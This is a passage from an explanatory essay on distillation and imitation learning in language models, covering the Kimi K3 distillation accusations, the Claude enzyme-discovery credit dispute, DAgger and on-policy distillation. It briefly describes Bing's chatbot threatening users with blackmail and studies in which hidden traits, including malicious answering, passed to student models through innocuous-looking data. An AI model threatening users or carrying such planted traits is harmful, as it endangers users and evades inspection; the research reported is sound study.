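pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the options, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose a teacher has to continue "She poured the tea into a", and only three words are possible:

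| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| mug | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The final answer, "cup", contains no information about mugs or shoes. The probabilities show that a mug is a much better guess than a shoe, and the higher temperature makes the difference large enough to affect training.

Take two student models that both give "cup" 60%. The first gives "mug" 30% and "shoe" 10%, and the second has those two the wrong way round. If they train on the word "cup" alone, each has a loss of −ln(0.6), or 0.51, so the loss can't distinguish them. If they train on the teacher's probabilities at T = 3, the loss is

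loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ)

where *q* stands for the student's probabilities at the same temperature. The first student's loss is 0.84 and the second's is 1.01. Training will now correct the second student's preference for shoes, although nobody has poured tea into one in any of the examples.

Hinton and his colleagues distilled a teacher network that recognised handwritten digits into a smaller one, but left every 3 out of the images that the small network trained on. The small network was at first too reluctant to answer "3". Once they had adjusted for that, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could not have copied those answers, because its training included no 3s. It had presumably learned about them from the teacher's probabilities for other images, since a badly written 8 or 5 can look a little like a 3.

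Companies routinely use the method on their own models. DistilBERT, a 2019 compression of Google's language model BERT, has little more than half the weights and kept about 97% of BERT's performance on standard tests. Outsiders can't normally use the method because, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies selling access to their models don't reveal the necessary probabilities. The 2026 accusations are therefore about answers and written reasoning. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for the practice.

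### Style without ability

Early evidence suggested that copying taught a model very little. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and announced that they had nearly matched it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion weights. People who compared the replies rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators had closed little or none of the gap. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had often missed their mistakes.

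One of the tests used questions that people had typed into Google. The largest model answered 20% of them correctly before any imitation training and 15% after training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's conversations. ChatGPT itself answered 31% correctly. When the researchers trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, it reached 27%. Even in the study best known for showing that imitation fails, imitation worked well on the type of question the examples covered.

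The results fit the homework comparison at the time, but they are now old and come from small models trained mostly on short replies without long reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models than to collect more imitation data.

### The distilled R1 models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%.

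DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's answers, and that version solved 47.0%. In the homework analogy, the pupil who copied did far better in the exam than the one who did the exercises. More practice might have narrowed the gap, and the copying still depended on exercises done earlier, because R1 itself had learned through reinforcement learning.

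The 2024 problems had been on the web for almost a year, so these scores could include remembered answers. The 2025 competition took place after DeepSeek had released the models, so it was a cleaner test. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues included it in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested many small reasoning models under the same conditions. Many of the gains others had claimed for reinforcement learning on such models shrank or disappeared. Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning held up more consistently across the tests.

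Distillation seems able to teach a model new methods, and not just make it more likely to produce solutions it could already have found on a lucky try. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A distilled R1 model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than its undistilled counterpart, even when both had many attempts.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), by Yuetai Li and colleagues, found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer often learned more from short, simple solutions than from the long reasoning of the strongest teachers, so Tramèr's book can be too advanced for its reader. Most of this evidence also comes from mathematics, where new problems are plentiful but still resemble the old ones, so it shows only near transfer.

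Distillation can also add a skill in a very different area, translation. The cloud company Together AI noticed that a Qwen model answered in Thai when asked for Lao, a related language. *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how the company fine-tuned the model on Lao translations by a larger Kimi model. The student reached 93% of its teacher's score without losing its Thai. Together AI sells the service it used, so it had a strong incentive to choose a successful example. Still, the student learned to translate sentences into a language it had previously confused with Thai.

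### How much of Kimi K3 is Claude?

None of this shows how much the accused companies gained. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, made a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. That much data could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected the effect on its next model to be negligible.

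Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial to the quality of the Chinese models. A teacher's outputs sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so using them well is a research problem in itself. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, a teacher assesses the student's own attempts. Lambert also doesn't accept that a student must stay behind its teacher. He believes that Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

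Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions, concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the benefit from distillation is "unclear and disputed". They compare the distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a famous rival's dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe. This improves on the homework comparison because the owner ends up able to cook the dish. But a distiller doesn't recover the recipe, which would be the teacher's training data and methods. He gets a model that has learned to match the teacher's answers, like a second cook who has practised until her dishes taste the same, and it may go wrong on requests he never sent to the teacher.

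That last possibility is testable. A US State Department cable from April, quoted in The Standard, claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation match the originals on selected tests but not in full. K3's results partly fit this claim. In offensive cybersecurity tests by British and American government institutes, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin but beat the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A system built on K3 also did far worse than Astra on First Proof's mathematics questions. But a model built independently with fewer chips, or with less training on those subjects, might have the same weaknesses.

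The evidence on the other side isn't conclusive either. K3 came top of a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Fable. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese laboratories merely distil American models. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, and Gudibande's raters preferred style to substance in much the same situation. Users of a coding tool can at least run the program to see whether it works.

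To measure the disputed data's contribution properly, someone would have to retrain K3 without it and compare the two versions. Judge Chhabria wanted the same comparison for Llama and the plaintiffs' books. Only Moonshot could do it for K3, and it has little reason to spend the money.

### A love of owls

Distillation can also transfer traits that a reader could not find in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked for its favourite animal, the copy's answer was "owl" about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

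Harmful traits carried over as well. One teacher had earlier been trained on insecure code, which led it to give malicious answers. A student trained on that teacher's numbers also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning that every model could learn. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs will also move the student's weights in the same general direction. The student then becomes more like the teacher even on subjects unrelated to those outputs.

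A skill can also pass between models this way. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no purpose. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to match only those three outputs on images of random noise, so its training included no digits or labels. The second network identified more than half of the real digits in a test, where guessing would get 10%.

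Nothing like this happens to a pupil who copies a list of numbers from a classmate. It probably didn't happen between Claude and Kimi K3 either, since they have no known base model in common. It is more of a concern for a company that distils its own models, because the teacher and student are much more likely to share their starting weights. Checking the teacher's answers for errors won't reveal what else the student is learning from them.

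## Is a language model a puppet, and whose skill does it show?

A distilled model can work without its teacher, but a puppet stops moving when the puppeteer lets go. People who compare a language model to a puppet usually mean that its skill belongs to someone else. Some use the comparison almost the other way round, with the neural network as the puppeteer and the character that talks to the user, such as the polite assistant in ChatGPT, as the puppet. The first version implies that the machine has less skill than it appears to have, while the second implies that it may have more.

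### A marionette and a very large table

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and behaves like a person, but a computer on Mars controls its movements by radio. Martians have given the computer a vast list of what a typical person would do in every situation. If the body talks well about the weather, the credit belongs to the computer or the Martians rather than to the body.

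In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), another philosopher, Ned Block, had already described a machine with such a list inside it. Its programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When a person types a line, the machine looks up a conversation that starts with that line and replies with the second line of that conversation. After the person's next line, it looks up a conversation that starts with all three lines so far, and so on. For an hour, it could pass for an intelligent person on any subject. But Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and credited everything clever in its replies to the programmers. He wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

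Removing the source stops Peacocke's marionette, which falls over if someone jams the radio signal, but Block's machine would keep talking even if its programmers all retired. Its replies came from the programmers, but that doesn't show that it lacks skill, because a pupil's algebra also comes from her teacher and we still credit the pupil when she passes an exam. A better reason for denying the machine any skill is that it has only the replies. It couldn't regenerate one that someone deleted, so it fails Yudkowsky's test.

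Nobody could build the table. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a text is 100 tokens long, or about 75 English words. The number of possible texts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored one text on each atom would need 10³⁹⁰ universes. Block's programmers could leave out the gibberish, which is nearly all of these texts. But if just ten tokens made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts would remain, or 10²⁰ for every atom. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had memorised whole books, take up about 140 gigabytes, which is far too little to store such a table.

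A language model therefore can't be Block's lookup table, and it must compute most of its replies. This doesn't show how general its methods are. The two-digit rule for addition also stores no sums, but it fails on longer numbers. The arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 each cover a narrow range of cases. A model can also answer many questions with stored answers, without storing every possible text, because people often ask the same questions.

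### The character on the strings

A pretrained model continues text, so engineers can turn it into a simple chatbot by putting a script in front of the user's message. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives a few lines of sample conversation. The most plausible continuation is then what such an assistant would reply. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result as role-play.

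"Role play with large language models" compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because an ordinary actor studies a part in advance and the model does not settle on one. In the paper's example, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A model may not have chosen an object at all, since it only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. A player can check this by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that fits all the answers just as well. A model that writes private notes before it replies could avoid this by writing down its object, such as "teapot", at the start.

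The part a model plays can also change during a conversation. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users with blackmail and professed its love for one. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the stock characters in the training text, who include many rejected lovers and rogue computers. They don't think such episodes reveal the network's true personality, because on their account it has no personality, beliefs or goals of its own. In terms of the puppet analogy, there is no puppeteer with its own aims.

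In a similar metaphor used by people who work on AI safety, the pretrained network is a stage that produces mechanical dolls to act out whatever play someone names. Later training is a puppeteer who keeps one agreeable doll in front of the audience. The characters come from human writing, so a network trained only on weather records would have storms on its stage and no dolls. The dolls also have parts in common. For example, if the network has never learned some fact, none of its characters will know it, even those who are supposed to be experts.

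In 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave a related account of Claude, in which pretraining produces many possible characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This helps to explain an odd result from the research on distillation, where a model trained on insecure code began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. If the training examples look like the work of someone who sabotages software, training on them may favour a character who is malicious in general.

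The role-play account fits some models better than others. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models that had been pretrained on human text and not trained further. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever solves the problem. A method learned this way need not belong to any character in the training text.

### Playing an expert

A film actor can play a mathematician by copying an adviser's work onto a blackboard. A language model playing a mathematician has no adviser unless someone has put the answer in the prompt or the training data. If the character produces a correct proof that nobody had written before, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of the Erdős problems, the network must have supplied the mathematics, and the proof is no weaker because the mathematician is a role.

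A character's failure doesn't show that the network lacks the skill, because a network can play someone less able than itself. Asked to play a six-year-old doing homework, a model may write that 47 + 38 is 75, having forgotten to carry. A tester who saw only that answer would underestimate the model. The mistake even takes some skill, since it is the kind a child would make. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the network's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. "Sum" is a little loose, but they are right that no single character shows everything the network can do.

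Some failures come from the network rather than the role it is playing. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which therefore names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. Asking the chatbot to play a football historian won't help, because the network never learned the 2022 result. A tester who suspects that a role is hiding an ability can change the role and ask again. If the chatbot fails in every role, the network probably lacks the ability, although the tester may have missed a prompt that would have brought it out.

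Sounding like an expert is also much easier than being one, as early models that imitated ChatGPT showed. A tester therefore has to score the character's work and ignore how expert it sounds.

### A horse that could read people

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans, who appeared to add, tell the time and spell, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A committee looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Von Osten was sincere, and Hans could often answer strangers when his owner was away.

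Hans would have passed the most familiar test of a transferable skill, because he could answer sums he had never heard before. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst caught him by using questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. In one test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans, so that nobody present knew the total. Hans usually got it wrong, though he was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and he could see them. Pfungst worked out that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner moved. People bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and, without realizing it, straightened up a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number.

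Hans had a real skill, but it was reading people's unintentional cues rather than arithmetic. It carried over to people he had only just met. Pfungst later learned it himself and could tap out numbers that other people were thinking of.

More than a century later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, described an image classifier that did something similar. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard collection had the same source tag in a corner, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. It no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag from the photograph, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. The held-out photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the classifier could do well on an ordinary test set by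 using them.

Language models can use cues too. In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave several models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions, and the models usually did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly without being given the images. The models may have remembered the questions or made sensible guesses from the wording.

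A user can unintentionally help a language model, as Hans's questioner helped the horse. Someone who asks "Isn't the bug in the date function?" has already suggested where to look. Someone who knows the right answer and regenerates the reply until it appears is using their own knowledge to decide when to stop, much as the questioner signalled when Hans should stop tapping. One way to remove this kind of help is to have a person who doesn't know the answer write the prompt and choose the final reply before anyone checks it.

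Such help is a problem only if the model gets credit for what the user contributed. Gilestro points out that people use "LLM" for at least five things: a pretrained model, a chatbot, an agent with tools, a person and a model working together, and a finished product that may combine several of these. He makes his strongest claims about intelligence for the last three and very few for the pretrained model alone. This is sensible, since the software around a model can change its score enormously, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But the success of a combined system doesn't show which part has the skill. Hans and his questioner were good at arithmetic together, and anyone buying the horse would have needed to know that only the questioner could add.

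### Who found the jumbotrons?

In September 2026, scientists began to argue over this sort of credit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The system resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses and which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats provides guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

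The search used nearly 950 copies of a Claude model, Mythos 5, working as agents for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on 20. This took about 210 million tokens, an average of roughly 1,000 per enzyme, so the agents can't have studied most of them closely. They wrote their own software to do much of the filtering.

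The important step came when one agent sent another to inspect the DNA just before the genes for an unusual group of these enzymes. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the second agent loaded the stretch as plain text, a long string of A, C, G and T, and noted that the repeats were visible to the naked eye. It counted them, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for a person to read. The instructions were to look for unfamiliar genes next to the enzymes and did not mention repeats.

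The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene for a second protein, and 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported that the enzyme was already known from earlier studies, so the novelty claim concerns the repeats and the second protein. The system differs greatly from CRISPR. The gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, against about 30 in CRISPR, and it lacks the cas genes that CRISPR depends on. Nobody knows what the system does, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active.

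A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer tells the story in detail in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and his group called them "jumbotrons". In 2023, a company he had advised filed a patent covering some of the enzymes. He says the group found the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but it had not published them.

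However, Mestre and his colleagues had used Claude regularly for about three years, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the jumbotrons. They had also shared with Claude their unpublished analysis of data from a 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA in a microbe during infection by jumbo phages. Anthropic's agents retrieved the same data and used it for the same purpose. Mestre found the resemblance striking, though he acknowledged that everyone in the field does much the same things, and a public record of RNA from jumbo phages is an obvious place to look.

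Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude had not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. These statements and Mestre's account can all be true, because he had not published and Claude could have found the repeats without his files.

At first, Mestre mainly worried that Anthropic had trained Claude on his work. By October he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He also told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken anything.

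Some evidence supports this. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The scientists also gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that he had discussed jumbotrons with Mestre for years. An expert who had heard such discussions might write a better prompt without having seen anyone's files.

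Experts could also have contributed their skill through Claude's training. Anthropic describes a single team whose work ranges from training Claude in biology to laboratory experiments. If the same experts chose both the biology examples for training and the question for the search, they contributed more than the prompt alone shows. That is only a possibility, and it would be a normal way to acquire a skill, since doctoral students also learn what to look for from people who already know.

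### How to divide the credit

Dated drafts could settle who saw the repeats first. Zimmer's newspaper has already reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. But if Claude found the array without access to his work, it showed the same ability whether it came first or second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, so more than one group may have been close.

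To test for a leak, an independent auditor could search Claude's training data for Mestre's text. Researchers could also have a model that finished training before his group found the repeats look for them. If it succeeded, that would show a model can find them without his files, but a failure would mean little because older models are weaker. The cleanest test would be Feldman's comparison of copies of the model trained with and without the disputed files. That would be very expensive, and if Anthropic's denial is correct, there are no files to remove.

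A much easier test would address a disagreement about how hard the systems were to find. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found them so quickly, because they are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences. But the repeats were obvious to the agent. Someone could mix stretches of DNA that contain the array with a thousand ordinary stretches from similar viruses, and give them to models from several companies and to biologists who had never heard of ART. If most of them noticed the repeats, the speed of Claude's discovery would no longer be suspicious, but it would also be less impressive.

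That test covers only the noticing. Anthropic's scientists chose what kind of enzyme to look for, and that choice may explain much of the success. To check, a person with no training in biology could write a new prompt, using five randomly chosen reverse transcriptases as the examples. Repeating the search many times with each prompt would show how often the agents find ART with and without the experts' choices. Outsiders would need Anthropic's exact prompts, which its report did not give, according to Zimmer, and the logs of any earlier searches that found nothing.

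On the present evidence, a leak seems less likely than substantial help from experts. Claude's best claim to credit is that an agent read a string of letters and saw a pattern that its instructions had not mentioned. But the agents delivered 20 reports, and people decided which finding to test in the laboratory and announce. If the other 19 were about as promising, that choice added little, but if they were mostly dull, the experts deserve some of the credit for picking out the discovery.

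## Is learning from demonstrations a kind of apprenticeship?

A doctoral student works on questions her supervisor chose, and in her first year she may depend on him for much else. Nobody calls her a puppet, because everyone expects her to need less help each year. People who compare a trained system to an apprentice accept that its skill came from someone else, but expect it to eventually do the work alone.

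### In the workshop

An apprentice watches someone skilled, tries the work, gets corrected and moves on to harder jobs. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described apprentice tailors in Liberia who learned to make clothes in reverse order. They started with finishing touches such as hems, which are easy to redo, then learned to sew the pieces together. Only later did they learn to cut the cloth, because a bad cut ruins the material. Lave and Wenger also described trainee butchers in American supermarkets who spent their days at a wrapping machine. They couldn't see the skilled cutters from there, so they learned little about cutting.

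Watching matters because a master can't explain everything. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that cyclists stay upright by following a rule that hardly any of them could state: for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn must depend on the speed. He thought an apprentice could pick up rules that the master didn't know he was following.

A language model learns grammar in much this way, since few of the people who wrote its training text could state the rules they followed. But for most work, it is a bit like an apprentice at the wrapping machine, because the web contains a huge number of finished essays and proofs but few of the discarded drafts.

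### Copying a driver

In plain imitation learning, engineers record what a demonstrator did in each situation and train a network to predict the action. Pretraining is imitation learning in this sense, because the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action.

The method has a well-known fault. Suppose a good driver records a hundred laps, all in the middle of the road. A network trained on them steers well in the middle but will eventually drift towards the edge. The driver never went there, so no recording shows what to do, and the network's next mistake is likely to be worse.

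Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let *e* be how often the learner's action differs from the teacher's in situations that the teacher gets into, and let *T* be the number of steps. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, then

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ e × T²

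With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, so a learner that is right 99% of the time might in theory go wrong on every step. In a less extreme case, a driver makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers from the first one. She will average about half a bad step in a drive of 10 steps and about 37 in a drive of 100, so a drive ten times as long has about seventy times as many bad steps.

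An apprentice avoids this because the master watches her work and corrects it. Ross and colleagues built the same idea into a method called DAgger. The teacher drives first, and the network trains on the recording. Then the network drives, and the teacher notes what he would have done in each situation it gets into. The engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain the network on everything and repeat. The limit is then roughly

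extra cost with DAgger ≤ u × e × T

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If u = 1, the example gives 1 × 0.01 × 100, or 1, instead of 100. But on a cliff road, where even the best driver can't undo a wrong turn, *u* could be as large as *T*, and the guarantee would be no better than before. The two values of *e* also measure different things. DAgger's learner has to agree with the teacher in the situations it gets itself into, and 1% may be harder to achieve there.

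Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that karts can fall off. The plain imitator got no better with more demonstrations, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain imitator often got stuck against one, where it had no example to follow. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but it then received corrections for that position.

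The benefit was much smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The program used its guess at each letter to help it read the next, and DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input. A language model writing a long answer is more like the kart, since everything it has written becomes part of its input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that carry out long tasks after training only on a teacher's outputs.

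### When plain imitation is good enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that correction has less of an advantage than the two formulas suggest. They considered the chance that the learner departs from its teacher anywhere in a run, without disputing the limit of eT² for a learner with a fixed error rate per step. If that chance is 1%, and a departure ruins all 100 steps, the average number of ruined steps per run is at most 0.01 × 100, or 1.

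They proved that more demonstrations reduce this chance, and that it need not grow with the length of the run. A departure can still cost more in a longer run, so the limit grows in proportion to *T* rather than T². The proof has four conditions:

- The training uses the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does.
- The network is able to represent the teacher's behaviour exactly.
- The network uses the same weights at every step.
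- The teacher always does the same thing in the same situation.

Under these conditions, no method of correction can do better in general, although it may still help with particular problems.

Language models satisfy the first and third conditions but not the fourth, because two people will continue the same sentence differently, and so will one person on different days. With such a teacher, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case. A small model that imitates a much larger one may fail the second condition as well. The kart may fail it too, because its steering was a simple weighted sum of the colours in the picture. That might explain why more laps didn't help. Foster and colleagues accept that correction probably helps in practice. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between the imitator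 and its teacher, but the results for generating text were less clear.

### Working out what the teacher wants

An apprentice who knows what the master is trying to achieve can handle situations the master never showed her. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give a program this advantage. Drivers balance speed, safe distances, choice of lane and so on. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted they could write down exactly how much weight they gave to each of these, which is Polanyi's point about cyclists. Their program therefore had to infer the weights from a demonstration.

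They assumed that the driver's goal was a weighted sum of known features:

reward = w₁ × (in a collision) + w₂ × (in the right lane) + …

The program starts with a random way of driving. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator's driving outscores its own by the most, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best way to drive for those weights. It adds the result to its collection and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator still scores higher than everything in the collection. When the demonstrator's lead is tiny at most under any weights, the program has a way of driving, or a mixture of several, that is about as good as the demonstrator's for any goal of this form, including the true one.

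One author demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each. In the style called "nasty", he hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 11.7% of the time. The program that learned from him was in a collision 13.3% of the time. In a separate test on a large grid, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than direct copying to come close to the expert's performance.

The program may still get the goal wrong, because many goals fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper by Ng and Stuart Russell, describes the whole set of rewards that a given behaviour would maximise. If every weight is zero, for instance, all ways of driving are equally good, so that goal fits any driver. In another of the five styles, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The program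 gave collisions a slightly positive weight (0.009), so the goal it inferred slightly rewarded them. This made little difference in the simulator, because the weight for the middle lane was 0.81. On a road with different traffic or lanes, two goals that fit the same demonstration could lead to very different driving, so a program that matches the master on the practised road may not match him on another.

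### A teacher who grades every word

Ordinary distillation is a form of plain imitation, but in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a beginner seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher who grades each of your own moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant".

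The grades come from probabilities. After the student has written an answer, the teacher network computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point:

penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is ln(50), or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. Training then makes the student less likely to produce the heavily penalised tokens.

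In one example, the answer to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero because they melt, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. A human teacher would have marked the answer wrong too, but penalising the start of the error is more useful.

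Thinking Machines began with a Qwen model of 8 billion weights that ordinary distillation had already brought to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation raised it to 70% with about 77,000 further prompts. The company estimates that more ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million prompts in all, and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on what one counts. Nobody ran that alternative, so the saving relies on extending a trend line. Qwen's own developers ran a more direct comparison:

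| Training after ordinary distillation | Score on the 2024 AIME | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Another of the company's experiments is better evidence that the student learns more than answers. The student attempted a single calculus problem 5,120 times, and the teacher graded every attempt. Afterwards the student scored about as well as its teacher on the AIME, which has no calculus. The teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, so the student presumably had most of the knowledge already and learned better ways to use it.

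As in ordinary distillation, the strongest teacher isn't always the best. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher in the experiments failed to help its student. A teacher's usefulness depended on whether its grades separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have some ability the student hasn't already encountered in training. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that training often stalls while the student is still quite unlike its teacher.

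DAgger's guarantee assumes a teacher who knows what to do after the learner's mistakes, which suggests one reason for such failures. A grandmaster can suggest a sensible move in a hopeless position, but a language model may have been trained on very little text like a weak student's muddled working. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's guidance was sometimes unreliable on text the student had written.

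The teacher can also be the same model with extra help. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the software company Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour into the prompt, then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. The training succeeds if the model passes a source-removal test, in which the hint is taken away.

### How much of an apprenticeship is it?

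The methods have different parts of what the tailors' apprentices had:

| Method | Watches a skilled performer | Attempts the work | Gets corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Yes | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | The teacher's choice at every step |
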